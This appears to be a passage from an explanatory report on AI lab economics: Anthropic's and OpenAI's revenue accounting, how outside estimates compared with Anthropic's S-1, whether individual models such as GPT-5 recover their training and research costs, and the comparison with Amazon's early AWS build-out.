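| Partner's share, booked as a selling cost | $20 | – |
| Compute | $50 | $50 |
| Other costs | $20 | $20 |
| Operating income | $10 | $10 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 37.5% |
| Operating margin | 10% | 12.5% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.00 | $1.60 |

Gross recording makes the lab's gross margin look better and its operating margin look worse. The gross margin improves because the partner's share is a selling cost, which is subtracted after gross margin is calculated.

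Anthropic records sales through cloud partners gross, while OpenAI records some of them net, including, according to Futurum Group, those Microsoft makes through its Azure cloud. Accounting professor Francine McKenna, interviewed in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says the treatment depends on which company is the principal, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. The terms of Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, give this some support because they name Anthropic as the seller, even though Amazon sends the bill. OpenAI has recently started selling through Amazon on similar terms, so it may record more of its revenue gross in future.

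The difference matters more each year because marketplaces supply a growing share of Anthropic's revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that this share rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. If the partners kept 20% of these sales, net recording would reduce the half-year's revenue from $16.3 billion to about $14.7 billion, and second-quarter revenue per dollar of compute from $2.08 to about $1.88. The true reduction could be larger because, according to The Information, Anthropic told some investors that it paid Amazon a substantially higher percentage than the 20% of revenue that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

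### Leaks and partners' filings

A leak can be accurate and still leave out what a reader most needs. An auditor had signed the leaked OpenAI accounts and the Financial Times verified them, yet published figures for the net loss differ by more than $20 billion. Another leak put Anthropic's cash burn in 2024 at $5.6 billion, but more than half of that was a single payment for access to data centres, so the total was far higher than the yearly cost of running the company.

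Partners that are themselves listed companies have to publish accounts, and some of a lab's results appear there. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and uses the equity method, under which an investor adds its share of the other company's profit or loss to its own. In its earnings release for the quarter that ended in September 2025, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI's losses had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. It put its stake at roughly 27% after OpenAI's restructuring that October. The simplest estimate of OpenAI's total loss for the quarter is therefore

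$3.1 billion ÷ 0.27 ≈ $11.5 billion.

This estimate of OpenAI's loss is rough. Microsoft's figure is after tax, and at the 21% US rate its share of the loss before tax would be about $3.9 billion. Microsoft's stake was 32.5% excluding OpenAI's most recent funding rounds, and that may be closer to the share it used during the quarter. Depending on which tax treatment and stake are used, the estimated loss ranges from $9.5 billion to $14.5 billion.

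Even the lowest estimate is nearly double OpenAI's average quarterly operating loss for 2025, about $5.2 billion according to the leaked accounts. Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's net loss, which probably includes revaluations like those that dominate Anthropic's net loss. So the $11.5 billion does not measure how much OpenAI's spending exceeded its revenue that quarter. In the following quarter Microsoft reported a net gain of $7.6 billion from OpenAI, largely because the restructuring had changed the value of its stake, not because OpenAI had become profitable.

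Amazon's filings are even less useful for judging Anthropic, because Amazon accounts for its investment differently, by recording changes in the value of its holding. In the first quarter of 2026 it booked a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the same quarter. The gain came from investors valuing Anthropic more highly, at $380 billion in February, up from $183 billion in September 2025. The value of the holding is also uncertain, as *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

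Suppliers' filings are better evidence of costs. SpaceX's filing, which became public months before Anthropic disclosed anything itself, included a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment, or $15 billion a year. But an outsider also needs to know the notice period, which Anthropic's S-1 later disclosed. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the SpaceX contracts have a 90-day notice period. Three months at the same price costs $3.75 billion.

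Many relationships do not appear in partners' filings. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the SEC in 2026 and counted eighteen relationships, such as supply contracts or shareholdings. The two sides named each other in only four of them, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Only Anthropic named its partner in eight, and only the partner named Anthropic in four, including Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Neither side named the other in the remaining two. An outsider who adds up a lab's obligations from its partners' filings will probably underestimate them.

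### How the estimates held up

The most contested estimate of Anthropic's finances came from a critic, the technology writer Zitron. In October 2025, he reported in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* that Anthropic had paid AWS $2.66 billion from January to September, more than its estimated revenue of $2.55 billion over the same months. Zitron got the bills from people with direct knowledge of them. He estimated revenue by dividing each run-rate reported in the press by twelve to get a month's sales, filling one gap with an assumed growth rate, and adding up the months.

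The amended S-1 gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Zitron's monthly figures add up to about $1.15 billion for the first half of the year and $1.42 billion for the third quarter, while Anthropic reported $1.16 billion and $1.38 billion. That is close for an estimate pieced together from phrases like "approaching $7 billion". It also suggests that the run-rates Anthropic gave out were honest, since the estimate relied on them.

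Zitron was also right about costs, as far as his information went. He warned that he could not see Anthropic's salaries or what it paid Google, and he guessed that its total compute bill was much larger than the AWS part. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $4.38 billion on compute and infrastructure in those nine months, or $1.72 for each dollar of revenue. If Zitron's figures are right, AWS accounted for about 61% of that. The share is approximate because he had cash payments and the S-1 records expenses, which can fall in different periods. Zitron wrote that either Anthropic cost far more to run than people knew or its revenue was worse than reported, and the S-1 supports the first explanation.

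Zitron's forecast did much worse. He doubted that Anthropic could stop burning cash because its costs were rising so sharply as its revenue grew. But his own monthly figures already showed the AWS bill falling from 227% of estimated revenue in January 2025 to 89% in September. By the first half of 2026, all of Anthropic's compute cost 55% of revenue, compared with about twice revenue a year earlier. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that, according to the prospectus, this happened because Anthropic had committed to much of its capacity in advance and revenue grew faster than the cost of that capacity. Zitron had treated compute as a cost that rises with every sale, but much of it was closer to a fixed cost like rent, so the ratio could worsen quickly if sales fell.

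The table compares the main outside estimates with the figures Anthropic later filed. The two third-quarter estimates date from October 2026, and the others are older.

| What outsiders reported | Estimate | Anthropic's filing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 (The Information) | $400m to $600m | $386m |
| Revenue, January to September 2025 (Zitron) | $2.55bn | $2.545bn |
| Compute, January to September 2025 (Zitron, AWS only) | $2.66bn | $4.38bn, all suppliers |
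| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 (Augment, from press reports) | $4.8bn | $4.73bn |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 (Bloomberg) | More than $11.5bn | $11.56bn |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 (Bloomberg) | $16.8bn | $16.96bn |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter of 2026 (Bloomberg) | 11% | 15% |
| First year without burning cash (Anthropic's forecast, via The Information) | 2027 | Cash surplus in first half of 2026 |

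Outsiders estimated revenue well from 2025 onwards, with every estimate in the table within about 2% of the filed figure. The 2024 estimate, interpolated between monthly figures of $8 million in January and $80 million in December, was too high. Estimates of costs and profit were less accurate. The third-quarter margin figure was four points too low, a gap of about $700 million, and there is no way to tell whether it was preliminary or excluded different costs from the filed one. Even Anthropic's own cash forecast was too pessimistic.

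Anthropic wanted people to know its revenue, so it often announced run-rates, which the press could check against each other. It had no such reason to announce its costs. The same is likely true of other labs, so a press report of OpenAI's revenue deserves more trust than a report of its margin or cash burn.

### What an S-1 leaves out

An S-1 reports past results, and critics said this made Anthropic's flattering. The October version had full accounts only to the end of June, so the latest quarter they covered was the profitable second quarter. For the third quarter it gave only revenue, as 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, from which Cape Fear Advisors calculated about $16.9 billion. In *Exit Liquidity*, Zitron (2026) accused Anthropic of choosing its timing to mislead investors. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare full quarterly statements to the standard an S-1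 requires, and expected the results in the next amendment. That amendment came a week later and included the third-quarter results, with an operating loss, so the charge that Anthropic hid the quarter fails. Zitron also argued that Anthropic's huge compute obligations make it a different company from the one in the second-quarter accounts. This is harder to dismiss, because past accounts cannot show how those obligations will turn out.

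Even recent accounts leave gaps. Before the S-1 filing, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* listed what investors lacked: audited earnings, cash flow, customer concentration and gross margin, which its analyst considered most important. The S-1 included the first three but not gross margin, because its single compute figure does not separate training from inference.

Anthropic's total compute spending sets a lower limit on its inference margin, counting only compute as a cost. Compute spending was 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the margin would have been 52% even if all of that compute had been used to answer customers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in May that the margin was in the mid-60s. The S-1 is consistent with a margin of either 65% or 80%. At 65%, about $1.5 billion of the quarter's compute spending would have gone to training and other work,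 and at 80%, $3.2 billion would have.

Anthropic also does not publish profit by product or by model, much as Amazon did not report AWS's profit separately before 2015. Anthropic's filing splits nine months of revenue into $26.3 billion from usage and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, but does not split costs the same way. So outsiders cannot tell whether subscribers on the $200 plan are profitable as a group, or whether any particular Claude model has earned back its training cost.

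Outsiders can see only part of the company's contracts, too. SEC rules allow a company to black out parts of the contracts it files, often including prices, if those parts are not material and the company treats them as confidential. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that Anthropic's Bedrock agreement combines a flat fee for infrastructure, a share of revenue and extra payments above certain levels of usage. If they are right about the extra payments, Anthropic's cost per sale will change as Bedrock grows, and an outsider cannot work out by how much.

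Outsiders can learn much less about the labs that have not filed. Anthropic's margins are a poor guide to OpenAI's, because OpenAI serves so many free users. The leaked accounts show that OpenAI lost heavily in 2025, but press reports of its 2026 results give revenue, an operating margin and cash burned, with no breakdown of costs. Outsiders cannot tell from those figures whether OpenAI loses money on the answers it sells, or makes a profit on them and spends it on building its next model. They do not have even total figures for the labs at Google and Meta.

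## Does each AI model earn back what it cost?

A lab can lose money every year even if each of its models earns back its cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is most associated with this argument, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has made a similar one. They say each model brings in more than it cost, but the money arrives after the lab has begun spending several times as much on the next model. If they are right, the losses come from growth in spending and should shrink when that growth slows. If models do not earn back their cost, slower growth in spending will not be enough to make the lab profitable.

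### Amodei's example

In a 2025 interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, Amodei described a lab that spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024 (Cheeky Pint, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*). In 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion training a successor, which earns $2 billion in 2025. By then the lab is spending $10 billion on a third model. Dubach discusses the example in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*.

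| Year | Spent on the next model | Earned from the current model | Company's result for the year | Lifetime result of the current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1bn | – | −$0.1bn | – |
| 2024 | $1bn | $0.2bn | −$0.8bn | +$0.1bn |
| 2025 | $10bn | $2bn | −$8bn | +$1bn |

Over the three years, the company loses $8.9 billion, although the two models it has sold make a combined profit of $1.1 billion. The $10 billion difference is the cost of the third model, which has not brought in any revenue yet.

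Much of the contrast comes from accounting rules, because a lab records research as an expense in the year it does the work. If it could depreciate its models over the year it sells them, as it depreciates servers, it would report a profit of $0.1 billion in 2024 and $1 billion in 2025. Its bank balance would be the same, and investors would still have to provide the $8.9 billion.

The example leaves out the cost of running the models, which Amodei included in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion. Meanwhile, the company spends $10 billion on the next model, so it loses $7 billion over the same period. Amodei called these numbers stylised, so they illustrate his argument but are not evidence about any real Claude model.

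### What has to be true

A model earns back its cost if

m × r × L > T + E,

where m is the gross margin, r is average monthly revenue, L is the model's selling life in months, T is the cost of the final training run, and E is the cost of the research behind it.

Labs do not publish revenue by model, so outsiders usually treat everything a lab sold while one model was its flagship as a single product. They estimate the margin from reports of the lab's inference spending. The result depends heavily on whether they include the cost of serving free users.

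A model's selling life starts at release and, for most purposes, ends when the lab releases a replacement. This slightly understates the selling life, because some customers keep using the old model for months.

T is the compute for one run, which outsiders can estimate from the number of chips and the time they ran. E is much harder to estimate because it includes experiments, abandoned runs, data and researchers' pay, and much of that work contributes to several models at once.

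### Epoch AI's accounting for GPT-5

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, is the most careful public attempt to estimate these terms. It studies GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Epoch revised the figures in March 2026 after people familiar with the matter provided new information. Epoch has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither reviewed the analysis.

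OpenAI's monthly revenue passed $1 billion in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. Assuming steady growth between those points, Sevilla and colleagues estimated $6.1 billion of revenue for the 127 days. To estimate inference costs, they started from a reported 33% gross margin for 2025, which implies that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference that year. They assigned part of that to GPT-5 in proportion to revenue and added some other computing costs, for a total of $4.3 billion. That leaves a gross profit of about $1.8 billion, or 30% of revenue.

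They also subtracted the pay of non-research staff ($1.2 billion), marketing ($0.5 billion) and administration ($0.2 billion). After these costs, OpenAI roughly broke even on running its models, before counting research. They left out the 20% or so of revenue that OpenAI owed Microsoft because this payment divides the proceeds between two companies and is of little use for judging the economics of models in general. OpenAI still had to pay it, about $1.2 billion at that rate.

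For research, they counted only what OpenAI spent between the release of its earlier model o3 in April and the release of GPT-5 in August, which they put at about $5.3 billion. In the terms of the formula,

0.30 × $1.45 billion × 4.2 months ≈ $1.8 billion, against $5.3 billion.

GPT-5 earned back about a third of its cost. To test this result, Sevilla and colleagues repeatedly drew each uncertain cost at random from a plausible range, and found a gross margin between 25% and 45% in nine cases out of ten. Even at 45%, gross profit would have been $2.7 billion, about half of what was needed to recover the model's cost.

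The research estimate contains two errors that nearly cancel out. Sevilla and colleagues assigned 35% of the year's research spending to those four months, but if spending grew 2.3-fold over a year, as they assumed, the share should be nearer 29%. Their $15 billion total for the year was also too low; OpenAI's leaked accounts later showed $19.18 billion. Correcting both errors gives $5.5 billion, close to the $5.25 billion that their figures imply.

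The choice of end date matters more. GPT-5.2 may have been a new model or a further development of GPT-5. If the two are counted together, they had been on sale for seven months by early March 2026 and had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, but their research costs would also rise to more than $7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues thought the two might break even after another three months, depending on how much of the research cost is assigned to them.

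### The cost of serving OpenAI's users

The leak also lets us check OpenAI's margin. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and a "cost of revenue" of $7.5 billion. Taken at face value, these figures give a gross margin of 43%, well above Epoch's 30%.

The gap probably comes from where OpenAI records the cost of free users. The Information reported that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. Adding Microsoft's 20% share of revenue, or $2.6 billion, to the paying-user cost gives $7.1 billion, close to the reported cost of revenue. The roughly $4 billion spent on free users would then be counted in sales and marketing, which rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues suspected the same thing when sales and marketing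 spending jumped earlier.

If this reading is right, OpenAI has several defensible margins for the same year:

| What counts as a cost of serving | Cost | Margin on $13.07bn |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | $4.5bn | 66% |
| Inference for all users | $8.5bn | 35% |
| Inference for all users, plus Microsoft's share | $11.1bn | 15% |

The 66% margin shows that selling answers was a good business. The 35% margin is the right one for judging whether a model pays for itself, unless free users would bring in money some other way. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom about 50 million paid. The $4 billion cost of serving the others in 2025 comes to a little under $5 each. According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI projects advertising revenue of $2 per free user for 2026 and up to $15 by 2030, so ads would not cover that cost at first but could later.

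The accounts also allow a direct comparison with Amodei's example, in which each model returns twice its cost the following year. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. In 2025 it had $5.6 billion left after cost of revenue, or 71% of its 2024 research and development spending. The $5.6 billion does not account for the cost of free users if OpenAI records that cost under marketing. Neither test supports the claim that OpenAI's models paid for themselves in 2025.

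### Margins and selling lives in 2026

Anthropic's margin has risen quickly. In May 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put it in the mid-60s. They estimated 38% for 2025 and −94% for 2024, which would mean the company spent $1.94 on inference for each dollar of sales in 2024. The 2025 estimate is close to Anthropic's December 2025 projection of about 40%.

After Anthropic's S-1 came out, SemiAnalysis raised its estimate of the inference margin to 85%. Its analysts discussed the filing on 27 October, and 许 summarised the discussion for a Chinese financial news site in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. The analysts thought that Anthropic kept almost 90 cents of each extra dollar of revenue after the cost of serving it. They attributed the high margin mainly to a rise in inference revenue per megawatt of computing capacity, from about $16 million the year before to more than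 $60 million. Palazzolo also used the 85% figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

PitchBook's estimate of a margin of about 44% for the second quarter now looks too low, because the company's total compute spending implies at least 52%.

At an 85% inference margin, about $3.8 billion of the second quarter's compute spending, more than two-thirds, would have gone to training, research and other work. Total compute spending is known, so any dollar an analyst subtracts from serving has to be added to the rest. A high inference margin therefore does not by itself make a lab's models look better.

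A higher margin shortens the time a model needs to earn back its research cost. With GPT-5's average revenue and research cost, that would have taken about 12 months at a 30% margin, 5.6 months at 65% and 4.3 months at 85%. GPT-5's actual selling life was 4.2 months.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). The SemiAnalysis discussion gave a similar figure for the third quarter, and one participant, Jordan Nanos, took the remaining 20% as a sign that large companies take time to upgrade. The share from new models is high partly because Anthropic is growing, and many of its customers have only recently started spending heavily. Still, it suggests that a model earns most of its money within about six months and a small amount for some time after.

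### A rough test for Anthropic

No one outside Anthropic can repeat Epoch's calculation for a single Claude model, but the quarterly accounts allow a cruder version. Suppose the models that sold from April to September 2026 have to pay for all the compute Anthropic bought in the previous six months. That was about $6.3 billion, including the part that served customers at the time. Revenue from April to September was $28.5 billion, and Anthropic's running costs other than compute were $12.7 billion. At an 85% inference margin, the models left

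0.85 × $28.5 billion − $12.7 billion ≈ $11.5 billion,

which is 1.8 times the $6.3 billion. At 65%, they left $5.8 billion, slightly less than the bill.

This test overstates the models' cost in some ways, because the $12.7 billion includes researchers who were already working on later models and $2.0 billion of charges for donations. It also understates the cost, because it leaves out what Anthropic paid its researchers before April, and because some of the models on sale by September must have used compute from the spring and summer. Anthropic's recent models probably earned back their cost, and much faster than GPT-5. How far they exceeded it depends on an inference margin that only Anthropic knows. They also did so while revenue more than tripled in two quarters, a pace that will not continue.

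### Objections to counting model by model

Patel's main objection was that labs have to keep training new models. If a lab stopped, he told Amodei, "you'd make profit for two months" and then lose your lead and your margin. Dubach similarly argues that open-source models would catch up with a lab that stopped and offer the same abilities at a much lower price. On this view, training the next model is a running cost, like a shop's stock, and it makes little sense to call a lab profitable without counting it.

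Amodei accepts that a lab has to keep training, because one that only served its current model would soon have no customers, but he argues that it does not have to keep increasing the share of its compute that goes to training. If a lab with $100 billion of compute a year raises training's share from 50% to 70%, the extra $20 billion buys a model with 1.4 times as much training compute. Multiplying compute by the same factor brings a similar gain in ability each time, so 1.4 times is a small improvement for the money, and the lab might do better to serve more customers. This is a good reason to think training will not take all of a lab's revenue. But Patel is right that whatever a lab must spend to keep its place is a cost of staying in business, so the profit on an individual model is not money the lab's owners can take out.

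It is also easy to make a model look profitable by counting too little of what it cost to develop. Counting only the final training run leaves out failed and experimental runs, and all costs other than compute. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, with about 40% going to staff, data and offices. Sevilla and colleagues said there was no clean way to decide how much of this spending to assign to GPT-5. They asked, for example, whether to include part of the cost of earlier reasoning models from which OpenAI learned how to build it.

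This works in both directions, since some of the spending before GPT-5 will also help later models. How an analyst divides the costs matters less over several generations. If the analyst assigns every research dollar to some model, the models' profits add up to the lab's total gross profit minus its total research spending. So if every model in a list looks profitable but the lab's combined gross profit is smaller than its past research spending, the list has left out some of that spending.

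A model's short selling life hurts a lab most when customers leave for a competitor. When a customer moves from one Claude model to a newer one, Anthropic keeps the revenue. GPT-5's problem was partly competition. Sevilla and colleagues thought Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base GPT-5 model within three months. They compared frontier models to infrastructure that wears out very fast, so a lab that relies on them has to keep replacing them.

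A lab can't simply keep selling a model for longer to earn back its cost, because prices fall too quickly. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites a 2025 Epoch AI finding that the price of a given level of performance fell by a median factor of 50 per year, ranging from 9 to 900 depending on the task. At a steady factor of 50, the price falls to about a quarter of its initial level after four months and a seventh after six. Even at a factor of 9, it falls to a third in six months. A lab that kept charging the launch price would soon be competing with much cheaper equivalent models.

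Anthropic is exposed to falling token prices because most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and their bills fall as soon as prices do (Kedrosky, 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*). Some customers are also looking harder at those bills. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

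The counterargument is that the median price applies to last year's abilities, while labs make most of their money from this year's. Anthropic's revenue still rose after its third-quarter price cuts, because customers used more. Some of the pressure may also be temporary. The lowest prices are below the cost of serving, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), and lenders are covering the difference. But this argument holds only for a lab whose newest model is clearly better than the cheap ones. Some SemiAnalysis analysts expected the second-place lab, which they took to be OpenAI, to end up with a smaller share and thinner margins. Others thought its long contracts and sales force would protect it.

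### What happens if spending stops growing

If Amodei's example is extended to 2026, the third model earns $20 billion, assuming it also brings in twice its cost. The company's profit or loss that year then depends on how much it spends on the fourth model.

| Spent on the fourth model in 2026 | Company's result if the third earns $20bn | If the third earns only $8bn |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn (ten times more again) | −$80bn | −$92bn |
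| $10bn (the same as before) | +$10bn | −$2bn |
| Nothing | +$20bn, then falling as the model ages | +$8bn, then falling |

When spending levels off, a company whose models earn back their cost moves from a large loss to a profit within a year. People similarly claim that AWS could have stopped investing and shown a profit. But as the right-hand column shows, the company loses money even with level spending if its last and most expensive model doesn't earn back its cost.

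If each generation returns k times its cost, after the cost of serving customers, and each costs g times as much as the one before, the company makes money while k is larger than g. In Amodei's example, k is 2 and g is 10. When spending stops growing, g is 1 and any k above 1 is enough.

On Epoch's figures, GPT-5 had a k of about 0.35, so OpenAI would have lost money on it even with no growth in research spending. To earn back the cost, OpenAI needed higher margins, more revenue per user or a longer selling life. In the rough test above, Anthropic's k was about 1.8 at an 85% inference margin. From April to September it spent about $11.1 billion on compute that did not serve customers, which is also about 1.8 times the $6.3 billion. The growth in spending therefore offset the return, and Anthropic's accounts do show it close to breaking even over those six months, with an operating profit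 of $0.4 billion. If it held research compute at $11.1 billion every six months and the next models did as well as the last, it would make about $9 billion per half-year. If revenue also stopped growing, profit would stay near zero.

Amodei thinks spending will eventually level off because compute can't keep growing so much faster than the economy. The industry's compute has been roughly tripling each year, while he expects even an economy transformed by AI to grow by 10% to 20%. In his example of what the business might then look like, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. The other half supports $150 billion of sales, so the lab makes $50 billion before its other costs. Such a lab makes money when the share of its compute spending that goes to training is smaller than its inference margin. Here the training share is 50% and the margin is 67%.

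But the lab has to order the compute before it knows the demand. If customers want only $100 billion of service, serving them takes a third of the compute, the rest goes to research, and the profit is zero. If demand is lower, the lab loses money no matter how good its models are.

Patel doubted that the margin would survive a levelling-off, because a lab can charge only for being better than the alternatives, which would catch up. Amodei answered that high entry costs would leave three or four firms, which would not compete away all their profits. Nobody can test either view yet, since spending is still climbing. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. With fourfold growth and a new generation of models every six months, Anthropic would need each generation to earn about twice its cost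 for the company to break even.

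## Why do people compare AI spending with the early cloud?

A lab whose spending grows faster than its revenue needs patient investors. OpenAI's operating loss topped $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second (Landymore, 2026). A common argument for patience is that Amazon once looked just as wasteful, but part of its spending went into AWS, its cloud business.

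Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet, so a customer who needs a hundred servers for an afternoon pays only for that afternoon. Amazon opened its storage service, S3, in March 2006 at 15 cents a gigabyte per month, and its computing service, EC2, that August at 10 cents an hour, according to GeekWire (2026). In its launch notice, AWS (2006) promised customers new servers within minutes. A provider can keep that promise only if it installs servers before customers request them. Early on, the EC2 team once ran so low on servers that its leader told engineers to shut down their test machines, which kept the service going for a few days until new racks arrived.

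Building too much capacity is also expensive. At 10 cents an hour, a unit of EC2 rented all year brought in $876, and one rented half the time brought in $438, although Amazon had paid the same for the machine. According to Malik's *Bezos dilemma*, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in November 2006 that unused capacity cost the company more than power, servers or staff.

### The argument

In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

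1. A cloud company has to build data centres and buy servers before customers can pay to use them.
2. While it grows quickly, it is paying for next year's capacity out of this year's revenue, so its spending looks excessive.
3. The buildings and machines last for years. Once revenue grows faster than spending, the ratio of spending to revenue falls and the business produces cash.
4. Amazon went through this, and the investors who doubted it were wrong.
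5. AI companies are now where Amazon was then.

If all of this is true, the labs' losses are a normal stage and investors can expect a payoff like Amazon's. A more modest version of the argument claims only that heavy early losses don't prove a business is bad, without claiming that AI companies are following Amazon's path. That is correct, but companies that later fail can also have heavy early losses. Anyone who predicts that the labs will succeed has to argue that AI resembles the cloud, and Amazon's history alone cannot show that.

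### Jassy's cash cycle

Andy Jassy, who ran AWS from its early years and is now Amazon's chief executive, explained the spending cycle in his 2026 letter to shareholders. AWS pays for land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking equipment 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers for them. The data centres then last more than 30 years, and the chips, servers and networking equipment last five or six. Jassy calls the returns attractive a couple of years after the equipment enters service. But when capital expenditure grows much faster than revenue, free cash flow suffers in the early years because the company is buying the next batch of equipment before the last one has paid off. He wrote that Amazon had "been through this cycle" with the first wave of AWS growth and liked the results.

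A simplified example shows how long this can take. Suppose a company doubles its equipment spending every year until the fourth year, then holds it level. Every $10 million of equipment starts earning the year after purchase and brings in $3 million a year after running costs for five years, a total of one and a half times its cost.

| Year | Spent on equipment | Cash from equipment in service | Free cash flow |
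|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | $0 | −$10m |
| 2 | $20m | $3m | −$17m |
| 3 | $40m | $9m | −$31m |
| 4 | $80m | $21m | −$59m |
| 5 | $80m | $45m | −$35m |
| 6 | $80m | $69m | −$11m |
| 7 | $80m | $90m | +$10m |
| 8 | $80m | $108m | +$28m |
| 9 | $80m | $120m | +$40m |

The company needs $163 million of outside money before its first surplus, even though every machine it buys is a good investment. Its largest loss comes in the last year that it doubles its spending. An investor who saw only the first four years would see losses growing every year, with no sign of stopping.

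Jassy was defending Amazon's plan to spend about $200 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, which GeekWire estimates is nearly all of its operating cash flow. He wrote that customers had already committed to a substantial part of the new capacity, citing OpenAI's promise to spend more than $100 billion with AWS. GeekWire reports that this promise runs over eight years and came with an Amazon investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon's reassurance to its shareholders therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI, which is losing large sums, can pay its bills, and some of that money may come from Amazon.

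### BOND's chart

The best-known chart comparing AI spending with the early cloud is in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a slide report from the investment firm BOND. It shows AWS's capital expenditure falling from 27% of revenue in 2013 to 4% in 2018, then rising to 49% in 2024. BOND labels the early years the "initial cloud infrastructure build-out" and the later ones the AI build-out. It attributes the fall to upfront investment slowing while revenue grew, and asks, "will AI follow?" From 2020, according to BOND, AWS raised its capital expenditure by about 30% a year to build infrastructure for AI, "potentially restarting" the cycle.

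According to a note under the chart, the figures are estimates by the bank Morgan Stanley. They equal AWS's net additions to property and equipment "less finance leases and obligations". AWS leased many of its servers in the 2010s, so including those leases would raise the 2013 and 2018 figures.

A falling ratio of spending to incoming cash also doesn't show that a build-out is profitable. In the example above, spending was 3.8 times the cash coming in during the fourth year and only two-thirds of it by the ninth. If each machine earned half as much, no batch would ever recover its cost, and the company would lose $20 million a year for as long as it kept spending. The ratio would still fall, from 7.6 to 1.3. It improves in both cases because spending stopped doubling. To tell a good build-out from a bad one, an investor has to know what the equipment earns over its life.

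BOND used AWS to represent the whole industry, but its measure, capital expenditure as a share of revenue, works badly for the labs. Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was about 3% of its revenue, already lower than BOND's figure for AWS in 2018, and OpenAI's was under 1% in the first quarter. Both labs are still building, but they rent computing capacity, so most of the capital expenditure appears in the accounts of companies like Amazon.

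BOND is more cautious in its text than in the chart. It warns that data centres often have long payback periods, especially for companies that build ahead of demand, and that newer entrants may wait quarters or even years for revenue to catch up.

### What people doubted in 2006

Amazon faced doubts when it launched these services. In the week S3 opened, The Register's *'Break up Amazon.com'* (2006) reported complaints from Wall Street after two years of falling profits. Safa Rashtchy, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, thought Amazon might "perpetually be in investment mode". Nick Carr, a writer on business technology, wanted the company to split its technology arm from its retail business.

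The worst reaction came in July, when Amazon (2006) reported that its free cash flow over the past year had fallen 23% to $375 million, mainly because it had spent more on technology and content. Quarterly profit had dropped from $52 million to $22 million, according to CNNMoney's *Amazon earnings fall short, shares tumble* (2006). The shares lost 21.8% in a day, their biggest fall in five years, according to The Seattle Times' *Amazon punished for lower forecast* (2006). Rashtchy lowered his rating and complained that Amazon disclosed too little for investors to understand its costs. Scott Devitt of the brokerage Stifel Nicolaus admired what Amazon was building, but doubted that investors would pay for the shares until the new projects produced revenue and cash.

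These complaints were not mainly about AWS, so people are mistaken when they cite the July crash as investors' judgment of the cloud. Amazon had also cut its profit forecast because it planned to lower prices and spend heavily on a toy store after its partnership with Toys "R" Us ended. EC2 did not open until a month after the crash.

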